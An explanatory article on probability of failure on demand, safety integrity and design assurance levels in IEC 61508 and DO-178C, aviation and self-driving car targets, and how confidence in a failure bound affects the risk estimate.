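# Assurance levels and the probability of failure on demand in safety-critical systems

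## What a probability of failure on demand measures

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do damage on a similar scale, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor or the flight controls of an airliner. Nobody can promise that such a system will never fail, so engineers set a limit on how often it may fail and gather reasons to believe it will stay within that limit. Assurance is justified confidence that it will. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a million demands as an example of such a limit. The paper uses the usual definition of risk, the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a given severity, limiting the risk means limiting the frequency.

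For a system that acts only when something has gone wrong, the bound is usually expressed as a probability of failure on demand, or pfd. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but the number is hard to interpret because it depends on more than the system.

### Demands, faults and failures

A reactor has a protection system in addition to the controls that run it from minute to minute. The protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and has to trip the reactor (shut it down) when these leave their safe range. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a demand, and years can pass between demands. For software, a demand is usually more than a single set of sensor readings. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, allows an input to be a whole trajectory, which is the series of values that the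 readings and the program's stored variables take over time. On that view, a pressure drop that takes forty seconds is a different demand from a drop of the same size that takes five, and a program may handle only one of them correctly.

If a demand arrives and the reactor does not trip, the protection system has failed. The cause is a fault, a defect in the design or the implementation, such as a wrong constant in a table of pressure limits. A failure is an event at a particular moment, whereas a fault can sit in a program from the day somebody writes it. As Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out, failure concerns software in execution, while most of the work of assurance consists of examining requirements, specifications and code, which can turn up faults but cannot exhibit failures. A faulty program may run for thirty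 years without failing, because no demand in those years happened to reach the fault. (A protection system can also trip a healthy reactor for no reason. That is a failure too, and an expensive one, but a pfd leaves it out.)

The remaining ingredient is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use. It specifies which demands occur and in what proportions. The pfd is then the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum, which in slightly simpler notation is

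pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here x runs over all possible demands, P(x) is the probability that a demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The formula assumes that the version of the system is fixed, that the system resets between demands, and that someone can tell failure from success without mistakes. Because the software determines only F(x), which is always 0 or 1, any value between 0 and 1 comes from the profile P(x).

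### Per demand or per hour

Flight controls operate continuously rather than on demand, so engineers use a failure rate for them, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives typical requirements for both measures: a pfd of 10⁻³ for the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for the flight controls of an aircraft. These figures cannot be compared directly to show that the aircraft software has to be a million times better, because a pfd is the proportion of demands on which a system fails, while a failure rate is a frequency in time. Converting between them requires knowing how often demands arrive.

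The right measure is usually obvious from the system's job. Littlewood and Strigini recommend plant operating time for process control and a count of demands for protection systems. But analysts have some freedom in choosing what counts as a demand. Rushby and colleagues treat a complete flight as one demand, and *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) suggests treating a single trip of a self-driving vehicle the same way. If the average flight lasts 90 minutes, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight.

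IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses an average PFD for functions that face no more than one demand a year, and a frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those that face more or run continuously. The abbreviation can mislead, because in the standard PFD means unavailability, the probability that the system cannot do its job when a demand comes. This measure suits hardware, which can fail without anyone noticing. A valve that seizes in March may stay useless until technicians test it in June. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) includes a case in which components develop defects hidden from automatic diagnostics at a rate of 1.35 per million hours and are tested every six months. The tests in that case miss some hidden defects, but if they found them all, such a component would be out of action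 for about 0.3% of the time on average, which is the rate multiplied by half the interval between tests.

Software fails by responding wrongly to certain demands while it is running, not by seizing. A chapter on the standard, *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, shows that a program that restarts between widely spaced demands has an unavailability of zero, however many of those demands it gets wrong. The PFD of the standard and the pfd of the software literature, used in the formula above, can therefore have completely different values for the same program.

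### From a pfd to a frequency of accidents

A pfd becomes a statement about risk once it meets the frequency of demands:

accidents per year = demands per year × pfd

Suppose a plant needs a shutdown once every ten years, and its protection system has a pfd of 10⁻³. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴ a year. Over forty years, the expected number of demands is four, and the chance that the system fails on at least one is about 0.4%. A hundred such plants would have about one accident a century.

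The calculation assumes that every unanswered demand ends in an accident. If operators or another barrier prevent the accident in half of these cases, the accident frequency halves. The frequency also depends on the demand rate, so a pfd means little by itself. The same system in a plant with a demand every month would result in 0.012 accidents a year, or one in about 83 years. Reducing the demand rate improves safety as much as reducing the pfd by the same factor, and may cost less.

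### The same software with a different mix of demands

The pfd depends on which kinds of demand arrive, as distinct from how often demands arrive. Suppose a protection program faces slow demands, in which conditions drift out of range over minutes, and fast ones, in which they do so within seconds. If it fails on one in 10,000 of the slow demands and one in 100 of the fast ones, its pfd is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each class is.

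| Slow demands | Fast demands | pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.10 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.50 × 10⁻² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻³ |

The program easily meets a requirement of 10⁻³ in the top row but misses it in the middle row, although its code is the same. Perhaps the owners changed the operational profile by fitting new pumps that stop more abruptly. Strictly speaking, a pfd is therefore defined only for a program under a given operational profile.

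Littlewood makes the same point about everyday software: an operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Zhao's example is a language model. In an evaluation that he cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two changed its inferred reliability substantially. (The mixes were illustrative; nobody had measured what real users ask.)

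The size of a single fault also depends on the profile, because Littlewood and Strigini define it as the probability that the fault causes a failure on a randomly chosen input. Fault sizes vary so much that counting faults is a poor guide to reliability. Adams's 1984 analysis of IBM software products, which Littlewood and Zhao both use, found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

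To estimate a pfd, testers have to draw test demands in the proportions they expect in operation, but the actual proportions may differ. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that no available technique could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. That is no longer quite true, because Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what one can claim when the test and operational profiles differ. For the two-class program above, one can reweight the averages, provided that the mix of demands within each class has stayed the same.

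### How deterministic software can fail at random

Some practitioners have long objected that a probability of failure on demand makes no sense for software. Hardware fails at random because metal fatigues and relays corrode, but a program does not wear out. If it fails on an input once, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic, and IEC 61508 classifies all software failures this way.

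Littlewood answers that "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault produces a failure, and he agrees that this mechanism is deterministic. But a plant's owner cares about when failures happen, which depends on when a triggering input next arrives. Events outside the program determine that, and nobody can predict them. The failures therefore form a random process even though every step inside the computer follows from the one before. Littlewood was still answering this objection in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, more than forty years after publishing his first paper on the subject in 1973.

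The answer seems right, but it shows only that a failure probability exists, not that failures occur independently and with a constant probability, as most of the simple formulas assume. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) describes experiments on two reactor-trip programs with known faults. When Bishop picked new random inputs for every execution cycle, the intervals between failures fitted a constant probability of failure. When he let each input drift by small random steps, as physical quantities do, the average failure probability per cycle stayed about the same, but the failures came in clusters. The chance of another failure was high just after a failure and fell with time.

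Bishop's explanation is that the inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie together in one region of the space of possible inputs, so a program that has just left that region is still close to it. This is much less of a problem for protection systems if their demands are years apart and the software resets in between, which is partly why the per-demand model suits them better than software in continuous use.

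### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a pfd tends to conflate. Even if you know a coin is fair, you cannot predict how it will land. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance in the world, and no amount of study removes it. If the coin may be biased, you are also unsure of the probability of heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge about the world, and it shrinks as you toss the coin and count the results.

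Both kinds of uncertainty can be expressed as a probability, but the distinction matters when events are repeated. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and we have no clue which. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. But the chance of ten heads in a row is about 17%, compared with about one in a thousand for a fair coin, because if the bias is towards heads, it affects every toss.

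A protection system is like the second coin, with its pfd as the bias. Chance determines which demand comes next, but the assessors also do not fully know whether the software contains faults or which demands trigger them. If they underestimate the pfd, they underestimate the chance of failure on every demand for the life of the plant, and at every other plant that runs the same software. Engineers therefore state how sure they are of a pfd as well as the pfd itself.

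### Two channels

Where one protection system is not good enough, designers add another. Each subsystem that can perform the safety function by itself is a channel, and a pair of channels that fails on a demand only if both fail on it is a one-out-of-two system, since one working channel out of two suffices. Littlewood and Rushby describe Sizewell B's arrangement. The Primary Protection System runs on about 100,000 lines of software. The Secondary Protection System is much simpler and hard-wired, and needs no software to work. If either of them requests a trip, the reactor shuts down. Because of the primary system's complexity, nobody thought it plausible to claim that its software was free of faults, and the requirement was a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. (At least one review, *Modelling software design diversity*, gives the stricter figure of 10⁻⁴.)

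A simpler case than Sizewell is a one-out-of-two system whose channels, A and B, each have a pfd of 10⁻³ under the same operational profile. In a million demands, each channel will fail on about a thousand, and the system will fail only on demands where both channels fail. If the channels fail independently, the two probabilities can be multiplied, which gives about one system failure in the million demands, or a pfd of 10⁻⁶. For the plant with a demand every ten years, adding a second channel no better than the first would then reduce the frequency of accidents from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ a year. However, the channels may not fail independently, in which case the pfd of the pair can't be calculated this way.

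## Weak, modest, strong and exceptional assurance, and the levels in standards

In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby name four levels of assurance by the pfd each can support. Weak assurance corresponds to about 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶, strong assurance to 10⁻⁹ and exceptional assurance to 10⁻¹². The levels are defined by these failure rates rather than by effort, so strong assurance is whatever suffices to justify a claim of 10⁻⁹. They don't measure how sure anyone should be of such a claim.

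This usage is informal, and no standard defines the words. Bloomfield and Rushby call their allocations speculative, because the right values would depend on how many systems are in service, how people use them and what harm they can do. The top of the scale is the least settled. They use "exceptional" when discussing existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and write only that "we might say" such a risk requires 10⁻¹², without giving a unit. If the unit is failures per hour, a million copies of a system running continuously would accumulate almost nine billion hours a year. The chance of a catastrophe would then be about 0.9% a year, which is uncomfortably high for an existential risk.

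### One failure in a billion flight hours

The figure for strong assurance comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It requires every such condition to be "extremely improbable", by which the FAA means that nobody expects it to occur during the whole working life of all the aircraft of one type.

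Bloomfield and Rushby turn the rule into a failure rate. All the aircraft of a modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in total. At about 90 minutes a flight, that is 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. One failure in that time is a rate of between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or roughly 10⁻⁹.

The rounding is generous for the busiest aircraft types. With a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10⁹ flights, the expected number of failures is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is about 78%. With 10⁸ flights, the chance is about 14%, which fits the rule much better.

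Historically, the number came from somewhere else. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers on meeting the rule, traces it to the certification of Concorde. The British authorities wanted the probability of all catastrophic failure conditions together to be at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that its systems could produce no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

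10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same calculation, starting from one accident in ten million hours. It adds that the European regulator plans to apply the result to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

On this derivation, the limit is 10⁻⁹ for one failure condition and 10⁻⁷ for a whole aircraft. If a hundred conditions were all exactly at their limits, an aircraft type that flew 1.5 × 10⁸ hours would have 15 catastrophes. The FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate. It does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and as a rule it allows no single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. But the wording "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ allows a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass.

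### The target for self-driving cars

Bloomfield and Rushby place fatal car accidents in the strong category too. American roads see about 40,000 deaths a year, and the rate of fatal accidents is a little over 10 per billion miles. A natural first target for self-driving cars is therefore one death per billion miles, about ten times better than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes 3.3 × 10⁷ hours, so the target is

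1 ÷ (3.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Bloomfield and Rushby write "around 10⁻⁷", which is about three times too lenient. The error does not affect their argument, because they already consider the target too weak. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that a ten-to-one improvement was "nowhere near good enough" because Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the public may want cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. With the corrected arithmetic, that means 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour.

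They compare this with the requirements for commercial aircraft, but the comparison mixes two kinds of total. The figure for cars covers every fatal accident from any cause, while 10⁻⁹ for aircraft covers one failure condition. Set against the 10⁻⁷ for a whole aircraft, a car at 3 × 10⁻⁹ would have to meet a limit about thirty times stricter. (An aircraft accident usually kills far more people, which is one reason not to read too much into either ratio.)

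### The levels in IEC 61508 and DO-178C

Industrial standards divide the scale into numbered or lettered levels. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has one band for functions that are rarely called on and another for the rest.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
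| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a thousand fails about once in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

Aircraft software has its own standard, DO-178C, from RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics. Its levels run from A to E, and engineers commonly call them design assurance levels, or DALs. The level depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. The rates in the next table come from the FAA's guidance. The last column gives the number of objectives that developers have to meet under DO-178C and, in brackets, how many of those someone other than the developer must verify.

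| Level | Worst failure condition | Allowed rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 (30) |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 (18) |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 (5) |
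| D | Minor: discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | 26 (2) |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

For minor conditions the figure is only a reference, and the FAA does not ask manufacturers to calculate anything.

DO-178C dates from 2011, and the FAA's August 2024 guidance, which replaced a version from 1988, still directs manufacturers to DO-178 for software. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the second edition of IEC 61508 in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), and a replacement is due. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps to revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

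### Why the unit matters

Bloomfield and Rushby write that weak and modest assurance correspond to the lower levels of these standards, DALs C and D and SILs 1 to 3. Whether this is right depends on the unit, as comparing the four figures with the bands shows.

| Word | Figure | If per demand | If per hour | If per flight hour (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | Between SIL 2 and SIL 3 | Too weak for SIL 1 | Enough for minor conditions |
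| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | Beyond SIL 4 | Between SIL 1 and SIL 2 | Enough for major conditions |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | Far beyond SIL 4 | Strict end of SIL 4 | Enough for catastrophic conditions |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | Far beyond SIL 4 | A thousand times beyond SIL 4 | A thousand times stricter than the limit for catastrophic conditions |

The aviation column is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's figures. For IEC 61508, their correspondence works if weak assurance means 10⁻³ per demand and modest assurance means 10⁻⁶ per hour. With the units swapped, both figures fall outside the standard's range, because 10⁻³ per hour is worse than SIL 1 allows and 10⁻⁶ per demand is stricter than SIL 4 requires. Bloomfield and Rushby note that there are many measures of reliability and that their general conclusions hold for all of them. That is fair for their main conclusion, that testing alone cannot establish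 very low rates, but someone who reads "modest assurance" in a specification still has to check whether the 10⁻⁶ is per hour or per demand.

The two channels at the end of the previous section each have a pfd of 10⁻³, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁻⁶, which is below the range of the strictest level in the standard. That should make an assessor suspicious of the multiplication.

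### Deriving a target for a fleet

A manufacturer can derive a target in the same way as the aviation authorities did. Suppose it expects to sell 2,000 industrial robots, each of which will run for 2,500 hours a year for ten years. The fleet will accumulate

2,000 × 2,500 × 10 = 5 × 10⁷ hours

Suppose also that everyone concerned will tolerate an average of five serious injuries from failures of the control system over those ten years. The limit is then 5 ÷ (5 × 10⁷), or 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. If the hazard analysis finds five ways in which the control system could injure someone, and the limit is divided equally among them, the target for each is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band.

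If the manufacturer sells ten times as many robots and the tolerable number of injuries stays at five, the target becomes 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the level rises to SIL 4, even though the robot's design is the same. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, calls this risk exposure, which grows with the number of systems and how long they run. A manufacturer that cannot build to the stricter target can limit sales or hours of use instead.

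The target depends just as much on how many injuries are tolerable. For a 95% chance of no injuries, the expected number has to fall from five to about 0.05, a hundred times lower. For the original fleet of 2,000, the target for each hazard is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, beyond SIL 4. Engineers can do this arithmetic, but they have no special authority to decide how many injuries are tolerable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a conference paper on what AI developers could learn from older industries, describes the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question with inconsistent answers. People seem to accept deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

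One of the five hazards might be that a person walks into the robot's work area and the robot does not stop. If someone does so once in every 100 hours of running, and every missed stop causes an injury, the stopping function needs a pfd of

(2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour) ÷ (10⁻² demands per hour) = 2 × 10⁻⁶

This requirement is beyond SIL 4 in the per-demand column of IEC 61508, but SIL 3 when expressed per hour. The per-hour column applies because each robot faces 25 such demands a year, well over the per-demand column's limit of one.

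### What a level requires of developers

A level sets a target and also determines how much work the developers have to do and of what kind. The FAA reasons that engineers can test simple systems exhaustively or inspect them completely, but not complex ones, because nobody can enumerate all the states or run all the tests. For complex systems, developers can instead use what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process meant to minimize errors in requirements, design and code. The more severe the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be.

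DO-178C requires more thorough testing as the level rises from C to A. At Level C, the tests have to execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they also have to make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is slow and the pilot has moved the lever, Level A tests have to show that changing only the speed can change the result, and that changing only the lever position can too.

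IEC 61508 grades techniques in a similar way. It highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a specification or a program, for writing the software requirements at SIL 4, but makes no recommendation about them at SIL 1. Its scale for this kind of rigour is called systematic capability and runs from SC 1 to SC 4. As far as design faults are concerned, a component rated SC 3 is suitable for a function that must meet SIL 3. Engineers often conflate the two scales and speak of "SIL 3 software". IEC lists a clearer separation between the required SIL and the achieved capability among the changes in the third edition, and IEC (2026) describes extended requirements for SC 3 and SC 4 in the part on software.

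Reaching the next level sometimes requires different methods, not just more work. Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistical testing and operating experience, together with some analysis, can make a plausible case at modest criticality. At higher criticality, the main evidence has to come from analysis of the program, and tests support it, for example by checking that the analysis tools work. In their conference paper, they warn that developers of everyday software cannot reach this higher level by trying harder with the methods they already use.

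### Does rigour imply a failure rate?

RTCA warns in DO-178C that developing software to a level does not assign it a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use the levels as they use failure rates for hardware. A team that has met all 71 objectives of Level A therefore cannot conclude from this that the software fails no more than once in 10⁹ hours, or enter that figure in the aircraft's safety analysis.

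The 10⁻⁹ target and Level A both follow from the severity of a catastrophic condition. Nobody obtained the target by measuring how often Level A software fails. Moving from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and twelve independent checks, while the allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100. The additional work presumably removes some faults, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce failures by that factor, or by the same factor in every project.

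The FAA's guidance also separates the two. Its probabilities apply to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as components that wear out at a known rate, while development assurance deals with design mistakes. Dstl makes a related distinction between confidence from how people built a product and confidence from examining the product. A good assurance case needs both, because a team can follow a process faithfully and still make a mistake that the process does not catch.

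The argument for the levels is that they have worked. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the stage at which engineers check that software meets its safety requirements. They find this striking because the methods are elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The FAA also appeals to experience to defend its probabilities, which have not changed since Concorde. It argues that the safety aircraft have achieved in service with these methods remains acceptable.

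Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a few decades without such an accident amount to something like 10⁹ hours, more than any test programme could supply. A record of that length can support an accident rate somewhere near 10⁻⁹ per hour for this cause.

But the software levels account for only part of the record. Aircraft have redundant systems and trained pilots, and designers must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Airlines report incidents, investigators look into them, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet. Each of these safeguards prevents some software failures from becoming accidents, or removes a fault before it causes one. The record is therefore weaker evidence about a new program from an inexperienced team, and weaker still about an industry that adopts the checklist without these other safeguards.

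It also leaves out the accidents that did happen. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute these to flaws in the validation of requirements, the earlier stage at which engineers establish that the requirements would make the aircraft safe. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. MCAS met its requirements, but those requirements had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. The record therefore supports a claim that rigorous verification produces software that matches its specification, but the risk to passengers also depends on mistakes in the requirements.

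Bloomfield and Rushby argue from rigour to a failure rate only indirectly. In their longer report, a rigorous examination of the design gives the assessors confidence that the software contains few faults or none, and software with no faults cannot fail. This confidence is a degree of belief, such as 95%, and further reasoning is needed to convert it into a probability of failure.

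## Confidence in a failure probability

A complete claim about how rarely a system fails gives a bound p on the pfd, such as 10⁻³, and the confidence c that the pfd is below that bound, such as 99%. In their conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for both a judgment of how safe the system is and a measure of how sure anyone can be of that judgment. They interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

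People use "high assurance" to mean either a low probability of failure on demand (pfd) or high confidence in a claimed pfd. A team that is 99.9% sure of a pfd below 10⁻² and a team that is 70% sure of one below 10⁻⁵ could both claim high assurance. People also confuse the two in practice. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright observed in *Confidence* (2007) that people seem to expect more confidence at higher SILs, although the SIL bands specify only a failure probability.

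### The worst case

Someone who has to decide whether to start up a reactor needs to know what the two numbers amount to together. Bloomfield and colleagues turn them into one, the chance that the system fails on the next demand. They suppose that the assessors can justify a single belief, confidence c that the pfd is below p, and can say nothing more detailed. The cautious reading then takes the highest possible pfd on each side of the bound. If the bound holds, the pfd is p. If the bound is wrong, the pfd is 1, and the system fails on every demand. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

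chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − c) + c × p

For 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, the worst-case probability of failure on demand is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 × 10⁻². This is about eleven times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Tightening the bound therefore hardly helps, since 99% confidence in 10⁻⁶ still gives slightly more than 10⁻².

Safety teams that need a failure probability of 10⁻³ sometimes build a case for 10⁻⁴, reasoning that strong confidence in the stricter figure makes them practically certain of the looser one. Setting the formula's result, (1 − c) + c × 10⁻⁴, equal to 10⁻³ gives c ≈ 0.9991, so they need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. They would need 99.9% confidence even if they claimed that the system could never fail. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the confidence has to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would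 ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

### When the worst case is too harsh

A protection system with a pfd of 1 would fail its first test. Assessors who doubt a bound of 10⁻³ usually worry that the true figure is about 10⁻², perhaps because the testers overlooked a class of demands. If they can show that the true pfd is at most 100 times the bound, the pfd in the bad case is 0.1 instead of 1, and the result for 99% confidence falls from 1.1 × 10⁻² to about 2 × 10⁻³. But they have to justify this cap separately, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be harder to defend than the worst-case assumption of 1.

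Another way to soften the result is to state a second, looser belief. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system reaches SIL 3 and 99% confident that it reaches at least SIL 2. With the 90% alone, the worst case is about 0.1. With both beliefs, 90% of the weight goes to 10⁻³, 9% to 10⁻² and only 1% to certain failure:

0.9 × 10⁻³ + 0.09 × 10⁻² + 0.01 ≈ 0.012

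The formula also overstates the risk over a whole lifetime if someone treats its result as an ordinary pfd. At 1.1 × 10⁻² per demand, the plant that expects four demands in forty years would have a 4.3% chance of at least one failure. But the doubt is about the system as a whole, so it counts only once. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system is useless and fails on the first demand. Otherwise its pfd is 10⁻³, and it has a 0.4% chance of failing at least once in the four demands. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 1.4%.

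### The most likely pfd and the mean pfd

Assessors who can describe their beliefs in more detail can express them as a probability distribution over possible pfds. The chance of failure on the next demand is then the mean of the distribution, which can be well above the most likely pfd. A pfd cannot be less than zero, but it can be ten or a hundred times higher than expected, so the distribution tends to have a long tail on the high side.

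Bloomfield and colleagues use a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale. They put its peak at 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 band, and vary the width. With a narrow curve the mean is 0.004. With the widest of their curves it is 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1, and anything wider puts it inside SIL 1. An assessor with this curve thinks SIL 2 the most likely level and is 67% confident that the system is at least that good, but should expect it to fail about as often as a system on the edge of SIL 1. For a log-normal curve,

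mean ÷ most likely value = e^(1.5σ²)

where σ is the spread of the natural logarithm of the pfd. The ratio is about 3.4 for σ = 0.9 and almost 9 for σ = 1.2.

Bloomfield and colleagues tested whether real beliefs are this lopsided by describing a safety system to 12 experts and asking for their judgments in four rounds, the last after a discussion. Three experts had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident of SIL 2 or better, yet the pfd implied by their beliefs was 0.01, again on the boundary. A study of 12 people judging one system cannot establish how experts in general think, but the result makes a lopsided curve plausible.

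Safety assessors already had a similar rule of thumb. If the evidence points to SIL 2, they treat the system as SIL 1 because of the uncertainty. At Sizewell B, doubts about how the suppliers had developed the primary system's software led to a claim ten times weaker. This may be why published accounts disagree about whether the requirement was 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

The alternative is to gather evidence that makes the tail thinner. This lowers the mean even if the most likely value and the code stay the same. British regulators expect risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of the three authors, proposed that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the proposal by 2007.

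### The confidence that IEC 61508 requires

Bloomfield and colleagues searched the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 and found no explicit rule on how confident anyone must be that a function reaches its SIL. The figures it does contain concern narrower matters. Manufacturers needed better than 70% confidence in their data on hardware failure rates, and 70% for claims from operating history. A table of techniques gave 95% as an example of low effectiveness and 99.9% as an example of high effectiveness, and another part had examples at 95% and 99% for operating experience. Part 3, on software, did not contain the word "confidence" at all. (The 2010 edition has since replaced this text, so the details may differ now.)

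Seventy per cent confidence would be a weak basis for a SIL. On the log-normal curve that peaks at 0.003, the mean pfd at that confidence is barely inside SIL 2. In the worst case, 70% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻² is consistent with a system that fails on 31% of demands. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing the claimed SIL by at least two levels if the claim rests mainly on expert judgment and compliance with a prescribed process.

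### When the safety argument may be wrong

Much of the doubt about a bound is doubt about the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this to calculations of very unlikely disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A calculated probability holds only if the argument for it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a slip in the calculation. The probability to act on is therefore

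P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Setting P(disaster | flawed) to 1 gives the worst-case formula again. When the calculated figure is tiny, the total depends almost entirely on the term for flawed arguments.

The same calculation works for failure rates, and one can reverse it to find how low a system's failure rate must be when the argument for its safety is flawed. The table gives the average failure rate per hour at which the flawed cases alone would account for the entire target.

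| Chance that the argument is flawed | Target of 10⁻⁹ per hour | Target of 10⁻¹² per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

An assessor who is 95% sure of an argument for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ thus also needs some reason to expect 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the argument is wrong. For 10⁻¹², even if the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand, the system must still meet the airliner requirement of 10⁻⁹ when the argument is flawed, although nobody then has a valid argument that it does.

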